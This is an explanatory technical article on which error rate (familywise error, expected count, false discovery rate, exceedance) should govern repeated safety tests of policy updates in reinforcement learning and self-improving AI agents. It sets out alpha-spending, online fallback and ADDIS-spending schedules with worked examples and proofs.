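# Which error rate should a lifetime safety guarantee control when a policy is updated again and again?

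## What does a safety test on one policy update promise, and what happens when it is repeated?

Many automated systems choose their actions by a rule that changes while the system is in use. A diabetes treatment program sets a patient's insulin dose based on blood sugar and the next meal. A marketing system picks an advertisement for each web page visitor. An AI agent works through tasks using prompts and tools that it may rewrite. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its actions, such a rule is called a *policy*. As data come in, the operator or an automatic procedure proposes new policies, called *candidates*, to replace the one in use, called the *incumbent*.

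A candidate can look better than the incumbent by luck, so a careful operator runs a *safety test* before deploying the candidate. The null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data refute it, is that the candidate is unsafe. The operator approves the candidate only if there is strong evidence against that claim, and otherwise keeps the incumbent, however promising the candidate looks. The test can still reject a good candidate, missing an improvement, or approve an unsafe one. The designer caps the probability of an unsafe approval in advance, commonly at 5%, and this cap is the *test level*. But the cap applies to each test separately. A system in service for years may run the test hundreds of times, and the probability of at least one unsafe approval over that period can exceed the cap.

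### What the 5% refers to

A policy's outcomes vary from one *episode* to the next (an episode is one run of the task, such as a day of insulin doses), and researchers define the policy's performance as its average total reward over all possible episodes. This is written ρ(π) = E[R(τ) | π], where π is the policy, τ is the record of one episode and R(τ) is its total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy with a high average can still have very bad episodes, and a test of ρ(π) doesn't protect against them unless the designer accounts for them in the reward.

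The operator never observes ρ(π), only a finite set of recorded episodes. A different set would have produced a different estimate, perhaps a different candidate and a different verdict. The confidence level concerns this variation in the data. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, write the requirement as

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, a(D) is the policy it returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when the policy is unsafe. The definition of g includes the average over episodes. The probability is over the data D, and δ is the test level.

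Their worked example is insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes in a metabolic simulator, where g is the increase in hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood sugar) relative to the patient's initial policy. With δ = 0.05, the requirement means that if one reran the whole procedure on many independent data sets, at most 5% of the runs would return a policy with more hypoglycemia, on average, than the initial policy. It does not mean a 5% chance of hypoglycemia on a given day. In 200 simulated trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that increased hypoglycemia, whereas a standard learning algorithm often did.

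With 95% confidence, the algorithm either leaves the policy unchanged or returns a good one. This does not mean that any policy it approves is safe with 95% confidence. Thomas (2015), in the doctoral thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shows the difference with a deliberately useless algorithm that answers "No Solution Found" 95% of the time and otherwise returns an arbitrary policy. This algorithm meets the requirement because it returns a policy in only 5% of runs, so it cannot return a bad one more often than that. If the required performance is higher than any policy can reach, every policy it returns is bad, but it still meets the requirement. To limit the share of approvals that are unsafe, a designer needs a different metric, the false discovery rate.

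### Two meanings of "unsafe"

Researchers judge whether a candidate policy is safe against one of two reference points. Some compare it with a standard that stays the same as the system improves. In the insulin example, that standard is the patient's initial policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) also uses a fixed standard, defining a fine-tuned language model as unsafe if the expected harmfulness of its responses, as scored by a separate cost model, exceeds a set tolerance.

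Others compare the candidate with the incumbent. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply the strictest version in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, where any approval is an error unless the candidate is truly better than the incumbent. Approving an update that changes nothing therefore counts as an error, so they report strictly harmful approvals separately. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) is more lenient. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate is worse than the incumbent by at least a tolerated loss ε, the noninferiority margin. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) also allows some loss, relative to the policy that generated the data.

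For a single update, the two definitions often coincide because the incumbent is the initial policy. They diverge as more updates are approved. Suppose the floor is 0.60 and the incumbent has reached 0.85. A candidate at 0.62 is safe by the floor, so approving it doesn't count as an error even though it loses nearly all the progress. Comparing candidates with the incumbent prevents that, but if the comparison allows a margin, small losses can add up. If ε is 0.01 and each approved candidate is 0.009 worse than its predecessor, every approval counts as safe, but twenty of them lose 0.18 in total.

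Drug regulators call this slide "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. One of their approval rules tests each update against the first approved model, and another tests it against the current one, both at a constant significance level. An acceptable update may lose a little on some measures of accuracy, such as sensitivity, if it gains on at least one other. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that did not control the error rate across the sequence of updates. Setting ε to zero removes the permitted slide, but then even a harmless update passes only if it is shown to be an improvement.

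### High-confidence policy improvement

Many of these methods use a design from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). The user picks a performance floor ρ− and a level δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy with performance below ρ− is at most δ.

Finding a candidate means searching through many policies. If the algorithm tested just two unsafe policies on the same data, each at level δ, the chance of approving at least one could reach 2δ, and a real search covers far more than two. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data. The algorithm searches freely on a training set containing a fifth of the recorded episodes. Among the policies it predicts will pass the safety test, it picks the one with the best predicted performance as its only candidate. It uses the other four fifths only for the safety test, where it computes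 a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. This bound exceeds the true performance with probability at most δ. If the bound is at least ρ−, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

The recorded episodes come from older policies, so the algorithm has to reweight them. It multiplies each episode's return by the probability of the recorded actions under the candidate policy, divided by their probability under the policy that took them. This technique, importance sampling, gives an unbiased estimate of performance, but a few episodes can receive enormous weights, and a bound that allows for every such case is loose. On mountain car, a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car must get out of a valley, the fully rigorous bound yielded a safe improvement from 900 episodes. Bounds from Student's t-test or the bootstrap (resampling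 the data to gauge their variability) needed fewer. But these bounds rely on approximations, so Thomas and colleagues call the algorithms that use them "semi-safe".

Researchers still use the select-then-test design. Chittepu and colleagues applied it to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) builds on it to certify updates to multi-agent systems.

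### Repeating the procedure

The 2015 paper also includes Daedalus, an incremental version that runs the procedure in a loop. In each round it collects a batch of new episodes with the best policy approved so far, divides them between the training and test sets, searches for a candidate and tests it. If the candidate passes and looks better than every earlier policy, Daedalus adds it to the approved list and empties the test set. The user may raise the floor, ρ−, along the way so that candidates are compared with the current policy. In the experiments, ρ− stayed at an estimate of the initial policy's performance.

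In any one round, the probability of adding a policy below ρ− is at most δ. For k rounds together, the paper printed a bound of 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. The thesis already had the correct form. Both bounds are capped at 1. At δ = 0.05, the misprint would mean a lifetime risk of at most 10% however long the system runs. The correct bound is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, when it no longer limits the risk.

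The bound kδ follows from Boole's inequality, under which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If the events are independent, every candidate is unsafe, and each test errs with probability exactly δ, the probability of at least one unsafe approval is 1 − (1 − δ)^k, which is somewhat smaller than kδ. The erratum leaves open whether this smaller figure is a valid bound for Daedalus, whose rounds share training data.

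| Tests of unsafe candidates (k) | Independent tests, 1 − 0.95^k | Boole's bound, kδ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 100% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 100% |

The risk in real systems should be lower than the table shows, for two reasons. Only unsafe candidates count towards k, since approving a safe one is not an error. And a conservative test errs less often than its level allows. Thomas and colleagues found no errors in two of their three test problems and an error rate below 0.6% on mountain car. Still, the risk grows with each test of an unsafe candidate. At 0.6% per test, a hundred independent tests of unsafe candidates would have a 45% chance of at least one unsafe approval.

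All of this assumes that each test keeps its stated level, which may fail when data are reused. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from two others, picking the best of several candidates within a round and testing over many rounds. Those two arise even with fresh data, and a correction for the number of tests handles them. But when an agent uses its scores on a fixed benchmark to design its next candidate, the candidate depends partly on that benchmark, and a test on the same benchmark can err more often than its level allows, even on the next test. A variant called Daedalus2 has this flaw because it never empties its test set. Thomas and colleagues recommended it anyway because they judged the bias small compared with the benefit of more test data. That judgment is plausible when the test data influence later candidates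 only slightly, but it is harder to defend for an agent that reads its benchmark scores after every round.

### Many looks and many candidates

The table above assumes a new candidate at each test. An operator can also raise the risk with a single candidate, by testing it again whenever more data arrive and stopping at the first favourable result. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, when two treatments are equally good, a 5% test gives a false positive in 8% of trials with two equally spaced looks at the data, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. The risk grows more slowly than with separate candidates, because each look includes all the earlier data and so tends to give a similar result to the one before. With unlimited looks, a false positive is still certain.

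Research agents that generate and monitor their own candidates face both effects at once. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026) measured the combination for agents that search for profitable trading rules in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*. They simulated 3,000 research programs, each with 32 streams of fair coin flips (+1 or −1) over 768 trading sessions. The agent registered a stream as a candidate when its sum over the previous 64 sessions was the highest available and at least 20. It could register up to twelve candidates and registered 9.88 on average. Data reuse played no part, because only flips after registration counted as evidence and earlier flips don't affect later ones. No candidate had any real merit, so every promotion was false, which is the equivalent here of an unsafe approval.

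Benhamou and colleagues then compared three gates:

- Checking an ordinary p-value again and again, and promoting a candidate once it fell below 0.05, led to at least one false promotion in 93.07% of programs.
- A test that stays valid under continuous monitoring, with a separate 5% level for each candidate, cut this to 18.40%. The test keeps a running measure of evidence that, for a worthless candidate, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.
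- The same test with a single 5% budget, which all the candidates of a program had to share, cut it to 1.77%.

Correcting for repeated looks lowers a program's risk of false promotion from 93% to 18%, with the number of candidates and their nominal 5% levels unchanged. Accounting for the number of candidates lowers it further, to 1.8%. If a program's ten or so candidates are treated as independent, the risk per candidate is roughly 24% with repeated p-values and 2% with the valid test. Part of that gap arises because the valid test's 5% limit has to cover an endless future, while the programs stopped at session 768. Neither repeated looks nor the number of candidates is enough to explain the 93%. Repeated looks at one candidate would give about 24%, and ten candidates with one exact 5% test each would give about 40%.

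These rates are for programs in which every candidate is worthless, which is worse than the typical case. The share due to the number of candidates also depends heavily on how bad they are. In a separate simulation, Benhamou and colleagues took 24 fixed trading rules, removed any real edge by randomly flipping the signs of historical returns, and charged trading costs, so that the rules tended to lose slightly. Repeated p-values still produced a false promotion in 94.5% of runs. The valid test with a separate level for each rule did so in only 0.7%, even without a shared budget, because candidates clearly below the line seldom pass a valid test. Coin flips with a mean of zero are exactly on the line, where false promotions are most likely.

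## What does each error metric count?

In their trading-rule simulation, Benhamou and colleagues counted the research programs with at least one false promotion, so one false promotion within a program counted the same as several. This makes sense if a single mistake ruins the whole effort. The operator of a system that approves hundreds of policies may care more about the number or share that are unsafe.

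Each of these concerns has its own metric, and all the metrics use the same two counts. R is the number of candidates the system approves over its lifetime, and V is the number of those that are unsafe. The operator knows R but usually not V, because an unsafe candidate that passes the test looks just like a safe one. Both counts depend on chance, so the metrics are averages or probabilities over many imagined repetitions of the same lifetime.

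Two imaginary system lifetimes, A and B, show how the metrics differ. Exactly 100 policies are approved in each. In lifetime A, there is a 5% chance that all 100 are unsafe; otherwise, none are. This could happen if all the tests relied on one simulator, with a 5% chance that a flaw in it made unsafe policies look safe. In lifetime B, exactly 5 of the 100 are always unsafe. If tests erred independently, the errors would be scattered similarly, but their number would vary.

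| Metric | Formula | Lifetime A | Lifetime B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familywise error rate (FWER) | P(V ≥ 1) | 5% | 100% |
| Expected number of unsafe approvals | E[V] | 5 | 5 |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | E[V / max(R, 1)] | 5% | 5% |
| Modified FDR | E[V] / E[R] | 5% | 5% |
| Exceedance, with a threshold of 10% | P(V / max(R, 1) > 0.10) | 5% | 0% |

Three of the five metrics are the same for both systems, although most people would prefer one to the other. The FWER is far lower for system A, where the errors cluster and 95% of lifetimes have none, but it doesn't measure how bad the other 5% are. Exceedance, the probability that the unsafe share of approvals passes a stated threshold, is lower for system B, where every lifetime has errors but they never make up more than 5% of approvals.

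### Any unsafe approval, or the average number

The statistician John Tukey set out both the FWER and the expected number of errors in a 1953 monograph on multiple comparisons. According to *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons* (Benjamini and Braun, 2002), he wanted to help scientists judge results they had picked out from many tests. If a scientist runs 250 independent tests at the 5% level and there are no real effects, 12.5 results will look significant on average, so finding 18 is only weak evidence of a real effect. Tukey insisted on correcting for the number of tests, but called the difference between the two metrics "a far lesser point".

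That is a fair judgment when the error budget is small and the errors are roughly independent. V then approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. With a mean of 0.05, the probability of at least one unsafe approval is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%, so the two metrics nearly agree. With a mean of 5, which is a more realistic version of lifetime B, the probability is 1 − e^(−5), or 99.3%. The agreement also fails when errors cluster. With 100 approvals and an expected number of 5 unsafe ones, the FWER can be anywhere from 5%, as in lifetime A, to 100%.

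The expected number of unsafe approvals, E[V], has the advantage of being additive. If each test of an unsafe candidate errs with probability at most α_k, then E[V] is at most the sum of those levels, even if the tests depend on one another. Boole's inequality uses the same sum to bound the probability of any error, but that bound is uninformative when the sum exceeds 1, since no probability can. The bound on E[V] is still useful there. For example, 100 tests of unsafe candidates at the 5% level produce at most 5 unsafe approvals on average.

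Spjøtvoll (1972), in *On the Optimality of Some Multiple Comparison Procedures*, looked for the tests that maximise power while keeping the expected number of false rejections below a chosen limit when every null hypothesis is true. In common problems that compare several group averages, the best solution was to run an ordinary t-test for each comparison at a stricter significance level.

### The share of approvals that are unsafe

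Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) introduced the FDR in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* because they thought researchers often lost power by controlling the FWER when they didn't need to. In their view, the number of errors matters, but each error does less damage when it is one of many discoveries. Robertson and Wason (2018) give a medical example in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*. Choosing a single treatment in a clinical trial calls for controlling the FWER, because one false rejection can make the whole conclusion wrong. A study that screens genes for a link to a disease can tolerate some false leads, because a follow-up study will check them.

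Benjamini and Hochberg showed the gain in power on a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. One group of outcomes contained 15 comparisons. The trial report found lower hospital mortality with the new treatment, with a p-value of 0.0095 (the chance of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good). The standard Bonferroni correction keeps the FWER at 5% by testing each comparison at 0.05/15, or 0.0033. Three comparisons pass, but mortality does not. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the i-th with i × 0.05/15, and rejects every hypothesis up to the last one that passes. Mortality has the fourth-smallest p-value, so its limit is 0.0133, and it passes. The procedure needs all the p-values at once, so a system that must decide on each candidate as it arrives needs other methods.

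Any system satisfies FDR ≤ FWER ≤ E[V]. To prove this, compare three quantities within a single lifetime:

V / max(R, 1) ≤ 1{V ≥ 1} ≤ V

The middle term is 1 if the lifetime contains any unsafe approval and 0 otherwise. If V = 0, all three terms are 0. If V is at least 1, the middle term is 1 and the share on the left is at most 1, because V cannot be larger than R. Averaging the three terms over lifetimes gives the FDR, the FWER and E[V], in that order.

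If no candidate is safe, then V = R. The share is then 1 if the system approves anything and 0 otherwise, so it equals the middle term, and the FDR equals the FWER. The FDR and FWER are also equal in lifetime A, where unsafe approvals never occur alongside safe ones. In lifetime B, the 95 safe approvals reduce the share to 5%.

FDR control is strict until real improvements arrive, and it loosens as they accumulate. Suppose a system makes s safe approvals and, with probability p, one unsafe approval. Its FDR is p/(s + 1). To keep this at or below 5%, p can be at most 5% with no safe approvals, 25% with four, 50% with nine and 100% with nineteen. With 95 safe approvals, the system can make five unsafe ones in every lifetime, as in lifetime B.

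Tukey came to prefer the FDR in the 1990s partly for this reason. When only a few results look definite, they may all be accidents, so a strict standard is appropriate. A milder standard will not produce too many errors when most comparisons give a definite result.

The argument has a weakness for a system that updates itself, because the FDR counts every safe approval equally, however little it achieves. Under a definition with a margin, like that of Gao and colleagues, an update that changes nothing is safe. Nineteen such updates would allow one seriously harmful approval at an FDR of 5%. The strict definition that Wu and colleagues use prevents this by not counting an update that changes nothing as safe.

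The FDR is also lenient because it counts the share of bad approvals as zero when the system approves nothing. Benjamini and Hochberg considered averaging only over cases with at least one approval, but rejected this because no procedure could control it. If no candidate is safe, the share in those cases is always 100%. Counting empty cases as zero makes the useless algorithm in Thomas's thesis look safe unless the FDR covers many runs together. If every policy is bad, the algorithm's FDR is only 5% for a single run, because it seldom returns anything, but 99.4% over 100 independent runs.

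### Modified FDR and exceedance

The modified FDR, E[V]/E[R], divides one average by another. Benjamini and Hochberg also considered and dismissed this metric, because it always equals 1 when no candidate is safe. Adding 1 to the denominator solves the problem, but they called that "somewhat artificial". Foster and Stine adopted the idea in 2008, when they introduced online testing, in which the analyst decides on each hypothesis before seeing the next. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) gives their metric as E[V]/(E[R] + η), where η is a positive constant. With η = 1 and no safe candidates, a limit of 5% keeps E[V] below 0.053, so this metric is also strict at first.

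The modified FDR is easier to guarantee than the ordinary FDR. Javanmard and Montanari were the first to prove online control of the ordinary FDR, but their proof required independent tests. Xu and Ramdas (2020), in *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing*, explain that the same kind of procedure controls the modified FDR under the weaker condition that each test's false positive rate stays at or below its stated level, regardless of what the system has approved so far.

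But the two metrics can differ greatly when the number of approvals varies a lot. For example, a system might approve one unsafe policy in half of its lifetimes and 99 safe policies in the other half. On average, it makes 0.5 unsafe approvals out of 50 per lifetime, so the modified FDR is 1%, while the FDR is 50%. A manufacturer that pooled the approvals from thousands of such systems would correctly find that 1% were unsafe, even though half of its customers would own a system whose only approval was unsafe.

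The FDR is itself an average over lifetimes, and the share in one lifetime can be much higher, especially when there are few approvals. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, therefore developed procedures that limit exceedance, the probability that the unsafe share is greater than a threshold γ. They trace the idea to a 1982 paper by Victor. They also relate it to the FDR:

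(FDR − γ)/(1 − γ) ≤ P(V / max(R, 1) > γ) ≤ FDR/γ

With an FDR of 5%, the probability that more than 10% of a system's lifetime approvals are unsafe is at most 50%. A system could come close to that limit with an FDR just under 5% if it made 11 unsafe approvals out of 100 in 45% of its lifetimes and none in the rest. Conversely, limiting the probability of exceeding a 10% share to 5% only ensures an FDR of at most 14.5%. An operator who wants both guarantees at 5% therefore has to require both.

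Lehmann and Romano also studied the k-FWER, which is based on the number of unsafe approvals instead of their share. It is the probability of at least k unsafe approvals, so the ordinary FWER is the case k = 1. The k-FWER is 5% for every k up to 100 in lifetime A, while in lifetime B it is 100% up to k = 5 and zero for larger k. If the number of unsafe approvals, V, is Poisson with mean 5, the probability of 11 or more is about 1.4%. So when errors are scattered, an operator can rule out a large number with high confidence even if a few are almost inevitable.

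### Over what period?

All these formulas depend on when the counting stops. Later events cannot erase an unsafe approval, so the FWER never falls as tests accumulate, as Tian and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Online control of the familywise error rate*. A bound over the endless sequence therefore also holds at every earlier time. The same is true of the expected number of errors. A bound on only the first 100 tests, however, does not cover the 101st.

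The unsafe share can rise and fall as approvals accumulate. If the five unsafe approvals in lifetime B come first, the share is 100% after five approvals and 50% after ten, and it falls to 5% only at the hundredth. If they are the 20th, 40th, 60th, 80th and 100th approvals, the share never exceeds 5%. An FDR of 5% at a fixed end date is compatible with both histories, so online testing researchers usually require the FDR to stay below the limit at every test number.

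Even a guarantee that holds at every fixed time may not protect an operator who stops in response to events. Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, note that such a guarantee does not cover a time that depends on the data, such as the moment of the hundredth rejection, which statisticians call a stopping time. As an artificial example, suppose a system's first approval is equally likely to come at any test from the 1st to the 100th. That first approved policy is unsafe with probability 90%, and every later test approves a safe policy. At any test number chosen in advance, the FDR is at most 4.7%, because the system has usually either approved nothing yet or made many safe approvals since the first. But an operator who stops at the first approval ends up with an unsafe policy 90% of the time.

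Actual procedures need not behave this badly. Fischer and colleagues proved that many existing ones that control the FDR at fixed times also control it at stopping times, though sometimes at a slightly higher level. A stronger metric, which Xu and Ramdas call SupFDR, is the average over lifetimes of the highest unsafe share each lifetime reaches. Keeping SupFDR below 5% keeps the FDR below 5% at every stopping time. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026) shows by counterexample that the reverse doesn't hold. But Fischer and colleagues proved that if the FDR is at most α at every stopping time, SupFDR is at most α(1 + log(1/α)), which is about 20% for α = 5%.

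An exceedance guarantee must specify when control begins as well as when it ends. With a threshold of 10%, a single unsafe policy among the first nine approvals breaks the limit, so controlling exceedance from the start is as strict as controlling the FWER over those approvals. Xu and Ramdas let the user choose how many approvals to allow before control begins. They show that a longer delay gives more power, but the unsafe share has no exceedance limit during the delay.

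The table gives the guarantee for each metric over its chosen period, using example limits. None of the metrics measures how harmful an unsafe policy is or how long it stays in use.

| Metric and limit | Plain promise | What it leaves unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| FWER ≤ 5% | At least 95% of lifetimes have no unsafe approval | How many unsafe approvals the other lifetimes contain |
| E[V] ≤ 5 | Lifetimes have at most five unsafe approvals on average | The chance of at least one, which can be 100% |
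| FDR ≤ 5% | The unsafe share is at most 5% on average over lifetimes | The number of unsafe approvals, and the share in any one lifetime |
| Modified FDR ≤ 5% | At most 5% of approvals are unsafe when pooled over many lifetimes | The average share per lifetime, which can be much higher |
| Exceedance of a 10% share ≤ 5% | In at least 95% of lifetimes, no more than 10% of approvals are unsafe | The number of unsafe approvals, and the share in the other lifetimes |

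## How can the chance of any unsafe approval be bounded over an endless sequence?

Boole's bound on the FWER eventually reaches 100% if every test uses the same level, however low, and unsafe candidates keep arriving. *Alpha-spending* instead makes the levels shrink fast enough that their sum, even over infinitely many tests, is no more than a fixed budget α.

Such a strict guarantee suits systems in which mistakes affect later updates. If each approved model becomes the benchmark for the next update, FWER control makes it very likely that the benchmark improves every time (Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath, 2024, *An Exhaustive ADDIS Principle for Online FWER Control*). The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues also controls the FWER, because accepted edits cannot be undone (Sengupta, 2026, *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*).

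### The alpha-spending theorem

Suppose a sequence of tests meets two conditions:

1. Given everything that happened before test k (all data, candidates and decisions), the test approves an unsafe candidate with probability at most α_k.
2. The levels satisfy α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + … ≤ α.

Then the FWER over the whole endless sequence is at most α.

To prove this, let U_k be 1 if test k approves an unsafe candidate and 0 otherwise, so that V = U_1 + U_2 + U_3 + …. By the first condition, the expected value of U_k is at most α_k for every possible past, and therefore also on average over all pasts. Expected values add, even for infinitely many terms if none is negative, so

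E[V] = E[U_1] + E[U_2] + … ≤ α_1 + α_2 + … ≤ α

The FWER never exceeds E[V], so it is at most α as well.

Tian and Ramdas also bound E[V] in their proof, so an operator who uses alpha-spending to control the FWER also limits the expected number of unsafe approvals. This rules out lifetime A from the previous section, which has a 5% chance of 100 unsafe approvals. Under alpha-spending with a 5% budget, the chance of 100 or more is at most 0.05/100, or one in 2,000, by Markov's inequality.

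*Control of the mean number of false discoveries* (2007) notes that the Bonferroni correction can be used with a budget greater than one. An operator who cares only about the number of unsafe approvals can choose such a budget, but then has no useful limit on the FWER.

The tests need not be independent, because the proof adds expected values and does not multiply probabilities. Earlier results can determine which candidate comes next and how much data the operator collects for it, but each test must keep its error probability within its assigned level given those results. The simplest way to ensure this is to collect fresh test data for every candidate.

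### A schedule that never runs out

A convenient schedule is α_k = α/(k(k+1)). Each fraction 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so when the fractions are added, everything cancels except the first term and the last. The first n levels sum to α(1 − 1/(n+1)), which approaches α but never reaches it. For α = 0.05:

| Test (k) | Level, α_k | Sum of levels so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% |
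| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 4.17% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% |

If the operator knows there will be at most n tests, equal levels of α/n also fit the budget, as *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) notes. With n = 100, each test gets 0.05%. That is stricter than the endless schedule for the first nine tests and more lenient for the other 91, but it leaves no budget for a 101st test.

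The same schedule can also cover repeated looks at one candidate. *EvoSteer* (2026), which describes an agent system that evolves while in use, assigns the ℓ-th look at the j-th comparison a level of α/(j(j+1)ℓ(ℓ+1)), split evenly between the two possible directions of a difference. The levels still sum to α over all comparisons and looks.

### When candidates depend on the test data

If a developer tests every candidate on the same data and learns from the results, the first condition of the theorem can fail. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*. The simulated developer started with the best possible prediction model, so none of the 50 proposed changes could improve it. The developer tested all of them on the same 100 observations, learned only whether each one passed, and made further changes in the same direction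 as any that passed. With every test at a 10% level, the procedure approved at least one inferior change in 75% of runs. It also certified a gain of at least 0.02 in AUC (a measure of predictive accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the true AUC fell by 0.025 on average. Data reuse is only part of the cause, since 50 tests at a constant 10% level would produce many errors even on fresh data.

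Their remedy doesn't need the first condition. If the developer sees only "approved" or "not approved", the second candidate can take two forms, the third four, and so on, one for each sequence of earlier answers. Fifteen tests involve 32,767 possible candidates. The test data affect which of these the developer reaches, but not what the candidates are. The operator can therefore divide the budget among all 32,767 and apply Boole's inequality to the whole set. Each test must then be very strict, because an even split of a 10% budget leaves it a level of about 0.0003%.

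Feng and colleagues recover some of the loss by reusing the significance level of each test that approves a change. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 observations and mostly beneficial changes, the plain correction approved two changes on average. Reusing levels raised the average to 4.5, and methods that also used the similarity between successive models raised it to 5 and 5.5.

### Online fallback

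Plain alpha-spending uses up a test's level whatever the result. *Online fallback*, which Tian and Ramdas adapted from a procedure for fixed lists of hypotheses, passes the level on when a test approves its candidate. In the simplest version, the whole level goes to the next test:

α_k = α/(k(k+1)) + α_{k−1} if test k−1 approved its candidate, and α_k = α/(k(k+1)) if it did not

With α = 0.05, the first test has a level of 2.5%. If it approves, the second has 2.5% + 0.83% = 3.33%, and if that approves too, the third has 3.75%. As long as every test approves, the level is the sum in the last column of the table, so it climbs towards 5% instead of falling towards zero. After a refusal, the next test has only its own share, so if the third test refuses, the fourth has a level of 0.25%.

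Fallback can reuse the level of an approved test and still keep the FWER at or below α. If the approved candidate was safe, its test could not have produced an unsafe approval. If the candidate was unsafe, the lifetime already counts as a failure, and later errors cannot raise the FWER. Every approval before the first unsafe one was of a safe candidate, so only the levels of the refused tests and the current test count toward the FWER. Under fallback, these levels add up to the budget released so far, which is at most α.

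Tian and Ramdas proved the FWER bound for p-values that depend on one another in any way, as long as each is valid on its own. Fallback is never less powerful than plain alpha-spending, but *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), a review of the field, says the improvement is usually minor. When good candidates arrive at random among bad ones, much of the recycled level goes to candidates that should fail. The gain is noticeable mainly when good candidates cluster at the start.

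The bound on E[V] is less robust, because an unsafe approval also passes its level on, and the next unsafe candidate can use it. Let S be the sum of the levels at which the system tests unsafe candidates. Safe approvals pass on no more than safe candidates were given, so S is at most α plus whatever unsafe approvals pass on. If every test is valid given the past, an unsafe candidate tested at level α_k passes with probability at most α_k, and no level exceeds α. On average, unsafe approvals therefore pass on at most α·E[S]. This gives E[S] ≤ α + α·E[S], and since E[V] ≤ E[S],

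E[V] ≤ α/(1 − α)

For α = 0.05, the limit rises only from 0.05 to 0.0526. It cannot be lowered in general, because E[V] can reach it. If the designer gives the whole budget to the first test, and every candidate is unsafe and passes with probability exactly equal to the test's level, then E[V] = α + α² + α³ + … = α/(1 − α).

Without validity given the past, however, E[V] can be infinite. Suppose every candidate is unsafe and all the tests produce the same p-value because they rely on the same data. In 2.5% of lifetimes, that p-value is below the first level. Under fallback, the first test then approves its candidate, the second has a higher level and approves too, and the system goes on approving unsafe policies forever. E[V] is therefore infinite, even though the FWER is only 2.5%. Under plain alpha-spending, the levels would eventually fall below the shared p-value, and E[V] would be at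 most 0.05. So when tests share data, plain alpha-spending is the better choice for an operator who also wants to limit the number of unsafe approvals.

### ADDIS-spending

Fallback still charges in full for every refused candidate, however poor. *ADDIS-spending* (the name is short for "adaptive discarding"), also by Tian and Ramdas, charges only for ambiguous results. With their recommended settings, it works as follows:

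- If the p-value is above 0.5, the candidate looks hopeless, and the procedure discards it without charge.
- If the p-value is 0.25 or less, the candidate is probably safe, and again there is no charge, even if the evidence is too weak for approval.
- If the p-value is in between, the procedure deducts 4α_k from the budget.

The factor of four compensates for the tests that use none of the error budget. If a candidate is exactly on the line between safe and unsafe, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It lands in the middle band a quarter of the time, so the test uses α_k of the budget on average, the same as under plain alpha-spending. A clearly unsafe candidate usually has a p-value above 0.5, so testing it uses almost none of the budget on average.

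The levels start lower than under plain alpha-spending but fall more slowly. With the schedule above and α = 0.05, the first level is 0.625%, a quarter of the first level under plain alpha-spending, and it stays there until a p-value falls in the middle band. If two of the first twenty p-values fall in that band, the 21st test has a level of 0.10%, about ten times the 0.011% under plain alpha-spending.

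In exchange, ADDIS-spending needs stronger assumptions. The p-values of unsafe candidates must be independent of one another and of those of safe candidates, so the operator can't simply reuse test data. Tian and Ramdas offer a variant for tests that depend on recent earlier tests. It ignores the results of those earlier tests and assumes that each used up part of α. The p-values of unsafe candidates must also be "uniformly conservative", meaning that among those below any threshold, small values are no more common than if the p-values were spread evenly. For example, a p-value known to be at most 0.5 must have no more than a 50% chance of being at most 0.25. Standard one-sided tests of a normal mean satisfy this. Under these assumptions, E[V] is at most α, as with plain alpha-spending.

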